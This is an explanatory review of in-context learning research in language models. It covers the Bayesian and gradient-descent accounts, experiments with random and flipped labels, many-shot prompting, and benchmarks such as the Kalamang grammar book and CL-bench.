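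They tested the idea on artificial text generated from five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules for what tends to follow what. Small transformers trained on this text became more accurate when the prompt contained more or longer examples. Transformers trained on only one concept, or on random sequences, gained nothing from added examples. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set. Recurrent networks did better than transformers on this text, so the inference does not strictly require attention, although recurrent networks had failed on the handwritten characters of Chan and colleagues.

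### Fitting a model by gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Two papers written in parallel proved that a transformer can imitate this procedure while it reads a prompt: *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). Both studied linear regression, in which the learner looks for weights that turn inputs *x* into outputs *y* by multiplication and addition.

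The simplest case has one weight *w* and predicts $y = wx$. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the query 3. The starting weight is 0, the step size $\eta$ is 0.2, and the error to reduce is half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$, the gradient is $-(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = -10$. One step changes the weight to $0 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and the prediction for the query is $2 \times 3 = 6$.

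Now take a layer of linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns the matches between queries and keys into shares adding up to one. Let each example's key be its $x_i$ and its value be its $y_i$. The layer multiplies the query by each key, uses the results to weight the values, and scales the total by 0.2:

$$0.2 \times \big[(3 \times 1) \times 2 + (3 \times 2) \times 4\big] = 0.2 \times 30 = 6$$

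The answers agree because the two calculations differ only in the order of multiplication:

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

On the left, a learner first finds a weight and then applies it to the query. On the right, attention compares the query with each example and adds up the examples' answers in proportion. Attention therefore gives the result of a learning step although none of the network's own weights has changed. (von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of summing it, so in their notation the same step has size 0.4.)

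They also checked whether training leads a network to this solution. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples. Its predictions closely matched those of one step of gradient descent, including on inputs of a different scale from those in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one step of gradient descent.

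Networks with more layers outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. When *x* and *y* arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text, a two-layer network appeared to use its first layer to copy neighbouring tokens together and its second to take the gradient step. The previous-token heads that induction heads rely on do similar copying.

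Von Oswald and colleagues call these trained networks mesa-optimizers, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a trained network that itself runs an optimization procedure. Here that procedure is the gradient step on the examples in a single prompt.

### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a related equivalence that does not need simplified attention. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a feedforward layer, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *a* be the attention output for a query token on its own, and let *a′* be the output when the prompt comes before it. In the simplest version of the architecture, the prompt affects the feedforward layer only by changing *a* into *a′*. Removing the prompt and changing the weights instead would give exactly the same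 result:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a', \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Suppose that *W*, *a* and *a′* are single numbers instead of a matrix and vectors, and that *W* is 4, *a* is 2 and *a′* is 3. With the prompt, the layer computes $4 \times 3 = 12$. Without it, the weight would have to be 6 to produce 12 from 2, so the prompt has the same effect as adding 2 to the weight. In the full version, $\Delta W$ is the smallest change to the weights that reproduces the prompt's effect. It is a rank-1 matrix, so it changes how the layer responds to one direction of input and leaves its response to all perpendicular directions unchanged.

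The model never calculates this change. The change also differs from one query token to the next, so a prompt is not equivalent to one fine-tuned copy of the model. However, Dherin and colleagues found a single fixed change that approximated a prompt's effect in a one-layer transformer, by fitting it to up to 100 queries.

The equivalence holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it cannot by itself explain why trained models learn well from examples. Dherin and colleagues also write the weight changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any series of additions can be written that way. Their experiments with a transformer trained on linear regression are more informative. The implied weight changes reduced the error in a similar way to fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two sets of changes pointed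 in similar directions. The implied changes became smaller as the prompt grew longer, but they did not stabilize when a recurrent layer replaced attention. These experiments used small regression models, so they do not show that the resemblance to fine-tuning extends to language models.

### Do the accounts fit trained language models?

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a proof that a transformer can run an algorithm does not show that training will find it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make this their central criticism in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. The regression networks were trained only on sequences of worked examples, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution would also require more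 than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices contain far fewer values near zero.

Another difficulty, which Shen and colleagues raise, is that the construction of von Oswald and colleagues has the number of examples built into its fixed weights, but that number varies from prompt to prompt. The small regression problem above shows why the step size matters. If the prompt also contains (3, 6), the rule is still to double the input, but one step of size 0.2 now gives a weight of 5.6, which predicts 16.8 instead of 6 for an input of 3.

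Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B on four text-classification tasks. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but the order of demonstrations in a prompt did change the model's output. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on order, but the ones they tried were much less sensitive to it than prompting was. Switching from prompting to fine-tuning also changed the model's ten most probable next tokens more than reordering the demonstrations in a prompt did.

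Fine-tuning also needed far more data. When sorting news stories by topic, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, about the same as prompting achieved with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognise the task and use what it has already learned, whereas fine-tuning on so few examples overfits them.

This is good evidence that prompting a language model is not the same as fine-tuning all of it, but weaker evidence against a hidden gradient step on a small model somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues looked for such a step by fine-tuning only the value weights of a single layer, and they acknowledge that they could not search all the other possibilities. They also concede that the claim they tested, an equivalence for every pre-trained transformer and every task, may be too strong.

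*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the Bayesian account in a different way, by checking whether models obey the martingale property, which any exact Bayesian must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose someone has seen 50 flips of a possibly biased coin and gives the next flip a 30% chance of heads. If they repeatedly imagine flips 51 to 74 according to their own beliefs, their average prediction for flip 75 should still be 30%, because imagined flips provide no new evidence.

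Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. On the shorter runs, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. On the longer runs, more models fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diseases in words. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian's as they saw more flips.

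These results rule out exact Bayesian inference by the tested models on this kind of data, but not an approximation to it. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps, so Falck and colleagues gave most weight to short runs. Training to follow instructions may also have affected the results, since the older GPT-3 did better on the coin flips than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

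The tests also assume that the order of the examples shouldn't matter, but order usually matters in text. A model that did exact Bayesian inference with a prior based on ordinary documents could give different answers when the examples were reordered. In the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, where neighbouring tokens depend on each other, reordering four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10–40%. Sensitivity to order is therefore a problem for the simplest Bayesian model, but not for all of them. Whether in-context learning is Bayesian may also vary by task, and *AutoElicit* (2024) tests for this separately on each one.

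### A choice among algorithms

Researchers disagree partly because they look for one algorithm in every network. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on the same kind of regression problem and compared their predictions with those of standard methods. A one-layer network came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalising large weights. Networks with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which has no such penalty. Gibson and colleagues found that the strategy of their Markov-chain networks also varied, depending on the diversity of the data and the length of training.

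Ridge regression connects the two accounts because it is also the Bayesian answer to a common problem. Suppose the true weight comes from a bell curve around zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the outputs contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best Bayesian estimate of a single weight is then:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, the ridge penalty that best matched their large transformer was the Bayesian one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, at every noise level they tried.

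In the small regression problem, the estimate without noise is $10/5 = 2$. If $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 5, the estimate falls to $10/10 = 1$, which is also the result of one gradient step of size 0.1. The same calculation can therefore be both Bayesian inference and gradient descent. The Bayesian account specifies the best answer given the uncertainty, while the gradient-descent account describes a procedure for reaching an answer. The two accounts conflict when a network has too few layers, or has learned too poor a procedure, to reach the Bayesian answer.

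Akyürek and colleagues also looked for signs of the procedure inside a trained network by training small "probe" networks to read particular quantities from its intermediate vectors. The probes could recover the sum of the products of inputs and outputs from about layer 7 and the fitted weights from about layer 12, which is the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. The network encoded both quantities in a more complicated way than the hand-built constructions do, so it had not simply rediscovered those constructions.

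Recent theory has extended both accounts and the connection between them. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) applies the gradient-descent account to classification. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that changing a model's parameters and adapting to context are equivalent under conditions that include squared error and fixed features. Both then amount to kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression based on similarities between examples. Fixed features are a strong condition, because a language model recalculates its representation of each token from the tokens before it.

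Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) develop the Bayesian account in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. Their analysis keeps standard softmax attention and allows for errors that remain after pre-training. They also repeat the objection that studies of in-context learning as gradient descent use training data designed to teach it. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to bring under a single theory. None of these works identifies the procedure that a large language model uses on ordinary text.

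### What should happen as examples accumulate?

In the Bayesian account, each demonstration multiplies the odds of a task by how much more likely the demonstration is under that task than under the alternative. If each demonstration is four times as likely under task B, two are enough to overcome prior odds of 9 to 1 against B, five overcome 1,000 to 1, and ten overcome a million to one. Training can therefore make a task very improbable without greatly increasing the number of examples needed to bring it about. Enough examples can overcome any prior except zero. Once one task has nearly all the posterior probability, further examples of the same kind change little.

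The first few examples can also make the task less clear. In the table above, one demonstration raises the probability of B from 10% to 31%, so the model is less certain than with no demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues criticise earlier theory for implying that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity, and derive a threshold that takes uneven priors into account. This could help explain why one demonstration is sometimes worse than none, as it was for GPT-3 on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in their artificial language, but suggested that the unfamiliar layout of a few-shot prompt might cause it.

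In the gradient-descent account, examples that contradict training move the temporary model away from its starting point in proportion to its error on them. Suppose training set the starting weight to 5, which gives 15 for the query 3. One step of size 0.1 on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) moves the weight to 3.5. The answer is then 10.5, between the 15 expected from training and the 6 that fits the examples. More layers allow more steps and can bring the answer closer to 6.

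A model that chooses the most probable of a few separate tasks should switch abruptly, while one that takes gradient steps should shift gradually. But a gradual shift does not rule out Bayesian inference. If the prior is a bell curve centered on 5 and $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is again 5, the Bayesian estimate is also exactly 3.5.

In principle, testing models on new tasks distinguishes the accounts better. A Bayesian learner with a fixed list of tasks cannot learn one that is missing from it, and Xie and colleagues' transformers, trained on only five concepts, failed on unseen ones. Gradient descent does not rely on a list and can fit any rule its temporary model can express. But a Bayesian learner whose prior covers a continuous range of rules can also learn one that never occurred in training. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes transformers that imitated a Bayesian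 predictor and still generalised to classes of functions absent from pre-training. Whether a model can learn a new task may therefore depend more on the range of tasks in its training than on which algorithm it uses.

On either account, a false example can change the answer in the same way as a true one. The gradient step depends only on the numbers in the examples. The Bayesian update depends on how probable the prompt is under each task, so an example's source matters only if the model has learned that some sources give less reliable evidence of the task.

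## Do examples teach a model something new or only show which task is meant?

Worked examples in a prompt can help a model in two ways. In task recognition, the examples show which task is meant, and the model already learned that task in training. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to answers from the examples. The list of French words requires only task recognition. But if the examples are messages by two strangers, each marked A or B for its writer, labeling another message requires task learning, because the model has to work out from the prompt how each stranger writes.

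Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognized tasks it had learned in training. They described a spectrum that runs from tasks the training data contained in the same form, through familiar tasks in an unfamiliar format, to skills the model learns entirely from the prompt. They argued that translation had to come from training, but that GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the examples.

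The Bayesian account mainly describes task recognition, because in it the model chooses among tasks from its training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that a model pre-trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can pick up any of them efficiently from examples. They concluded that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. If examples could only identify tasks, a misleading prompt could switch a model to the wrong task but could not teach it a rule that contradicts its training.

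### Random labels

Most experiments on this question use classification, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", because researchers can change the labels in the prompt and leave everything else as it was. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. They also used each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label *y* that is most probable given the input *x*, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable:

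$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_y P(y \mid C, x) \qquad \text{channel: } \arg\max_y P(x \mid C, y)$$

Here *C* is the set of demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by only 0–5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered it by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5–16 points with the direct method, but only slightly with the channel method. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how the two are laid out, which supports task recognition.

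*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, by Yoo and colleagues (2022), argued that these averages hid large differences between tasks. They fitted a straight line to accuracy, *y*, as the percentage of correct labels in the prompt, *s*, changed:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Across 17 classification datasets, the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point drop in correct labels. With two possible labels, random labels are right half the time, so at this rate they would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where entirely wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by as much as 80 points.

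The studies disagree partly because they tested models differently. Yoo and colleagues mainly used the direct method, and found that models are less sensitive to wrong labels with the channel method. Sensitivity was also low on datasets where the models could barely do the task with correct labels. If correctly labeled examples don't improve a model's performance, wrong labels are unlikely to lower it much, so including such datasets makes labels look less important than they are.

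### Flipped labels

Random labels contain no rule to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels instead, so that every positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Answers were still scored against the true labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its normal accuracy, one that is influenced about equally by the examples and its training scores about 50%, and one that follows the flipped labels scores well below 50%.

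OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with 32 correct demonstrations and 22.5% with 32 whose labels were flipped. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%. Smaller models' accuracy changed much less. GPT-3 complicates the comparison by size, because even its version with 175 billion weights did not fall below chance.

Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a Google model, with Flan-PaLM, a version further trained to follow instructions. When they replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points, so it was better at learning a new mapping. But when they flipped the labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's did not fall below chance. The extra training seems to have strengthened the model's reliance on the labels' usual meanings more than its ability to learn new ones.

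*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when given eight correct demonstrations, and 47.4% when given eight with flipped labels.

| Model | Flipped demonstrations | Accuracy against the true labels | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, all sizes | 32 | No lower than guessing | Wei and colleagues |
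| text-davinci-002 | 32 | 22.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM, lowest result | 32 | 31% | Wei and colleagues |
| Flan-PaLM, all sizes | 32 | No lower than guessing | Wei and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, film reviews | 8 | 47.4% | Krishna Kumar |

On the two sentiment datasets, one flipped example lowered Llama's accuracy by 5–10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so its accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped. These results support a weaker claim than Krishna Kumar's conclusion that prompts cannot change what labels mean to models of this size.

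### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave task recognition an exact definition. If a model only recognises the task, its prediction should stay the same when it sees the example inputs and the labels as two separate lists, with no information about which label belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

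Pan and colleagues then compared three kinds of prompt. The first had correct labels, which allow both recognition and learning. The second had random labels, which allow only recognition. The third replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and gave no instruction, so the model had to learn the mapping from the pairs. They reassigned the replacements for every prompt because the models associated "0" with "negative".

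The experiments used 16 datasets and versions of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT with 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy hardly depended on the size of the model or the number of examples. Given eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points higher than guessing would. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct labels in ordinary words. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

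GPT-3 could therefore learn a new meaning for a neutral symbol, but in the tests by Wei and colleagues it could not learn the opposite meaning for a familiar word. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

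### Comparison with a conventional learner

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models against three expectations of an ideal learning algorithm. It should use the labels, eventually follow the data even when they contradict its starting preference, and give all the data equal weight. A model computes probabilities at every point in its prompt, so a single pass over a long list of examples showed how well it predicted after each additional example, until the context window was full.

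The models did use the labels. When a model could do the task, random labels almost always reduced the probability it gave to the correct answer, even if its accuracy hardly changed. This effect grew with the number of examples, which may be one reason Min and colleagues saw so little of it with 16 examples. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets.

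Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. The models had to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the researchers. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and Llama 2 improved with more examples. This is the clearest case of task learning in these experiments, although the models may already have had a general idea of how writing styles differ.

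The models met the second expectation only in part. With flipped labels, they learned to predict the flipped answer more often than chance, including some models that were small by the standards of Wei and colleagues. But they remained much less certain than with normal labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first but made no difference in the end. The models learned arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones.

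To test whether models give every example equal weight, Kossen and colleagues mixed examples with normal and flipped labels in the same prompt. Some prompts switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through, others did the reverse, and others alternated. Each complete prompt had the same number of both, but the predictions still leaned towards whichever kind came last.

### Artificial tasks and numerical functions

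Testing a model on ordinary classification tasks always leaves some doubt about what it already knew. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tried to reduce this doubt by using nine tasks built mostly from arbitrary symbols, such as checking whether a binary string has an even number of zeros or whether a path leads out of a maze. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE each made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt.

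Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and on seven of the nine tasks average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 examples. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks that seem similar. With the best prompt for each task, the four models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80% at counting zeros and 63% at checking maze paths. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a perfect score was 95%. A small conventional neural network reached 95% at counting zeros, but it was trained on 2,000 examples.

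With enough examples, the wording of the instructions hardly mattered, and a prompt with random words as instructions performed nearly as well as one with sensible instructions. But average accuracy fell slightly as the test items became less like the examples. It fell more than three times as steeply when the prompt had the model write out its steps as when the prompt contained only examples.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. This standard is demanding because the learner must also succeed on data from a different distribution than its examples. Learning theory usually requires success only on new data from the same distribution, but the models' average accuracy was only slightly higher on such data. De Wynter also bases the conclusion on the wide gaps in accuracy between similar tasks.

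Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, used numerical functions, which allow a comparison with the best possible learner. They drew functions at random from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. For the smooth functions in the study, the kernel was:

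$$k(\delta) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\ell}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the inputs, $\sigma_f^2$ sets how much the outputs vary, and a larger $\ell$ makes the function change more slowly. Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights received up to 49 slightly noisy input–output pairs, then predicted the output for a new input.

Akata and colleagues compared the errors with those of two simple methods. One copies the output of the nearest example. The other, Gaussian-process regression, knows the kernel and combines all the examples:

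$$\hat{y} = k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1} y$$

The vector *y* holds the example outputs, $k_*$ holds the kernel values between the new input and the examples, $K$ holds the kernel values among the examples, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise variance. The language models did much better than copying and generally came close to Gaussian-process regression as examples accumulated, even for functions of four variables. The two larger models did about equally well, and both beat the smallest.

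The models could not have memorised these functions, so they must have fitted them from the prompt. But their training data had surely included many columns of related numbers, and a model may recognise the general kind of problem before it fits the particular curve. Pan and colleagues likewise caution that what looks like learning a new mapping in their own results could be an advanced form of recognition. The difference between learning a task and recognising one is a matter of degree, as Brown and colleagues had suspected.

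### Order, format and reasoning models

Earlier work cited by both Min and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues found that models could be very sensitive to the order and format of a few examples. De Wynter found that shuffling the examples made little difference, particularly when there were many. These results are compatible because De Wynter's examples nearly all followed the same rule, so shuffling them did not change what the last few showed. In Kossen and colleagues' mixed prompts, the examples followed conflicting rules, and their order determined which rule the model followed.

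Format can matter even when it carries no information about the task. Pan and colleagues got better results with numbers and letters as abstract labels than with symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because numbers and letters are more common in training text. But in tests by Min and colleagues, templates written by hand for each dataset did not always work better than minimal ones.

It is unclear how much demonstrations still help current reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. De Wynter excluded such models and only conjectured that they would do better on the nine tasks but still be inconsistent and brittle. A model that follows instructions well probably needs fewer examples to recognise a task, but examples should still help when a rule is hard to put into words, such as the difference between two people's writing.

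### When a prompt can override training

A model can follow flipped labels without learning much from the prompt. It learned to tell praise from complaint in training, so it only has to pick up from the examples that praise is now called "negative" and complaint "positive". This is easier than learning from examples how to check a path through a maze, so a model that is poor at learning new skills in context may still be easy to redirect.

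Larger models were generally easier to redirect, but there is no fixed size at which this starts. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, fell to chance accuracy on film reviews after eight flipped examples, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, fell no lower after 32, although it was tested on a different mix of tasks. Training to follow instructions doesn't reliably protect a model either. It made PaLM more resistant, but text-davinci-002, which also had such training, followed the flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model.

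It is less certain whether more examples would complete the reversal. In the simplest Bayesian account, consistent evidence eventually overcomes any prior except zero. But in the models Kossen and colleagues tested, confidence in the flipped labels levelled off below confidence in the normal ones. The models' context windows held only a few thousand tokens, so the experiment could not test hundreds or thousands of further examples. Even a partial reversal can make a model unreliable. With flipped examples in its prompt, text-davinci-002 gave the wrong answer more than three-quarters of the time on tasks where it was normally right nine times out of ten.

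## How well do models use information they have just been given?

Suppose an airline changes its baggage rules this morning. A customer-service model can answer questions about the new rules as soon as they are in its prompt. It can also combine them with what it learned in training, for example that a cello does not fit under a seat. If the rules change again tomorrow, the airline only has to replace them in the prompt. Fine-tuning would take longer and might damage some of the model's other abilities, and the airline would have to repeat it after every change.

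But a model can have the right page in its prompt and still give the wrong answer.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Fine-tuning a model on a fact does not ensure that it can use the fact. A model fine-tuned on the statement that B's mother is A often cannot say who A's child is, a failure called the reversal curse. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the same facts more easily when they are in the prompt. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. The facts were fictional, and most of the sets used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers in pre-training.

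| Material | What the test asked for | Documents in the prompt, compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities | The name that fits a description | Nearly perfect, while fine-tuning scored close to zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | The same comparison in reverse | Somewhat better |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The conclusion that follows | Much better |
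| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense names | Reversals and deductions | Moderately better |
| The same articles | Deductions about a category that the articles only place in a larger group | Hardly better |

The fine-tuned model did worse than random guessing on the celebrities. In training, some celebrities appeared only with the name before the description, and others appeared in both orders. When the test gave a description of someone in the first group, the model always chose a name from the second, because it had learned to produce only those names after a description.

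Attention probably explains the difference, although the experiment did not test this. When the question comes after the facts in a prompt, the model can match the description in the question to the one in the document and retrieve the name beside it, whether the name came before or after the description. Fine-tuning had only trained the model to produce the description given the name.

The advantage of putting documents in the prompt has limits. With the documents in its prompt, the model did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 8 billion weights, did worse on some tests with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one family of models and no reasoning models.

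They then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They put the documents in a prompt, had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set worked much better than fine-tuning on the original documents alone, and often beat having those documents in the prompt. The documents already implied all the added statements, but fine-tuning on them had not made those statements available to the model.

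### Hundreds or thousands of demonstrations

By 2024, context windows of up to a million tokens allowed "many-shot" prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested such prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro and found large gains over few-shot prompts on tasks including translation, planning and mathematics. Solutions written by the model itself could replace human-written ones in the demonstrations, if the researchers kept only those with correct final answers.

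Kossen and colleagues could not settle whether a model can fully learn flipped labels when given enough demonstrations, because their models' context windows were too short. Agarwal and colleagues used many-shot prompts to flip the labels in a sentiment task. With a few demonstrations, the model was much less accurate at giving the flipped labels than the normal ones. With many more, the two accuracies were close, so at least one model can almost completely reverse the labels.

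Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy kept rising as the number of demonstrations grew into the hundreds or thousands, especially on tasks with many possible labels. Fine-tuning needed more data than prompting, but was sometimes more accurate when it had enough. Much of the gain from adding demonstrations seemed to come from having more relevant examples to consult, and little from processing all the examples together.

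More demonstrations do not help with every task. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure resembling differentiation in calculus, with its own rules for rewriting formulas. On this task, prompting generally beat fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding examples steadily improved the results of fine-tuning but barely changed those of prompting.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

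Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so it offers a realistic test of whether a model can learn something difficult from its prompt. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. They scored the models' translations by chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference.

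| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| A person who learned from the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Models in 2023 could read only part of the book at a time. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. Many people took this as evidence that a model could learn a language from a description of it.

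Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) challenged this interpretation in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*. A grammar book contains explanations, such as how the language marks possession, and many translated example sentences. When they separated the two, they found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. They also fine-tuned a conventional translation model on the examples, and it did about as well as a language model given the book.

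The model in these experiments learned to translate better from its prompt, but it learned mainly from the examples and made little use of the explanations. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks. A compact list of the language's features helped models judge whether sentences were grammatical and label the parts of words. It seems that models could use a rule when the task was about the rule itself, but had trouble applying many rules at once while producing a sentence.

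### CL-bench

Most practical uses of a prompt resemble the grammar book more than a list of demonstrations. A manual or a legal code states rules, and the model has to apply them to a case that the document does not mention. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, built a large test of this ability, which they call context learning. (Continual Learning Bench, which also goes by the name CL-Bench, is a separate test of learning across a series of tasks.)

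CL-bench has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Domain experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material, such as a fictional country's legal system, and altered some real material, for example by changing a mathematical definition. They took the rest from new or obscure sources, such as the manual of a recent product. The inputs average 10,400 tokens and run to 65,000, well within the context windows of current models. The prompt contains everything needed for the answer, so a failure cannot be due to a bad search. When the researchers removed the contexts, a model solved only 0.9% of the tasks.

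The experts also wrote a checklist for each task, with 16.6 yes-or-no items on average. GPT-5.1 marks the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every item. Human annotators agreed with more than 90% of a sample of its judgements.

Ten leading models, all with their reasoning modes on, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. More reasoning helped a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort.

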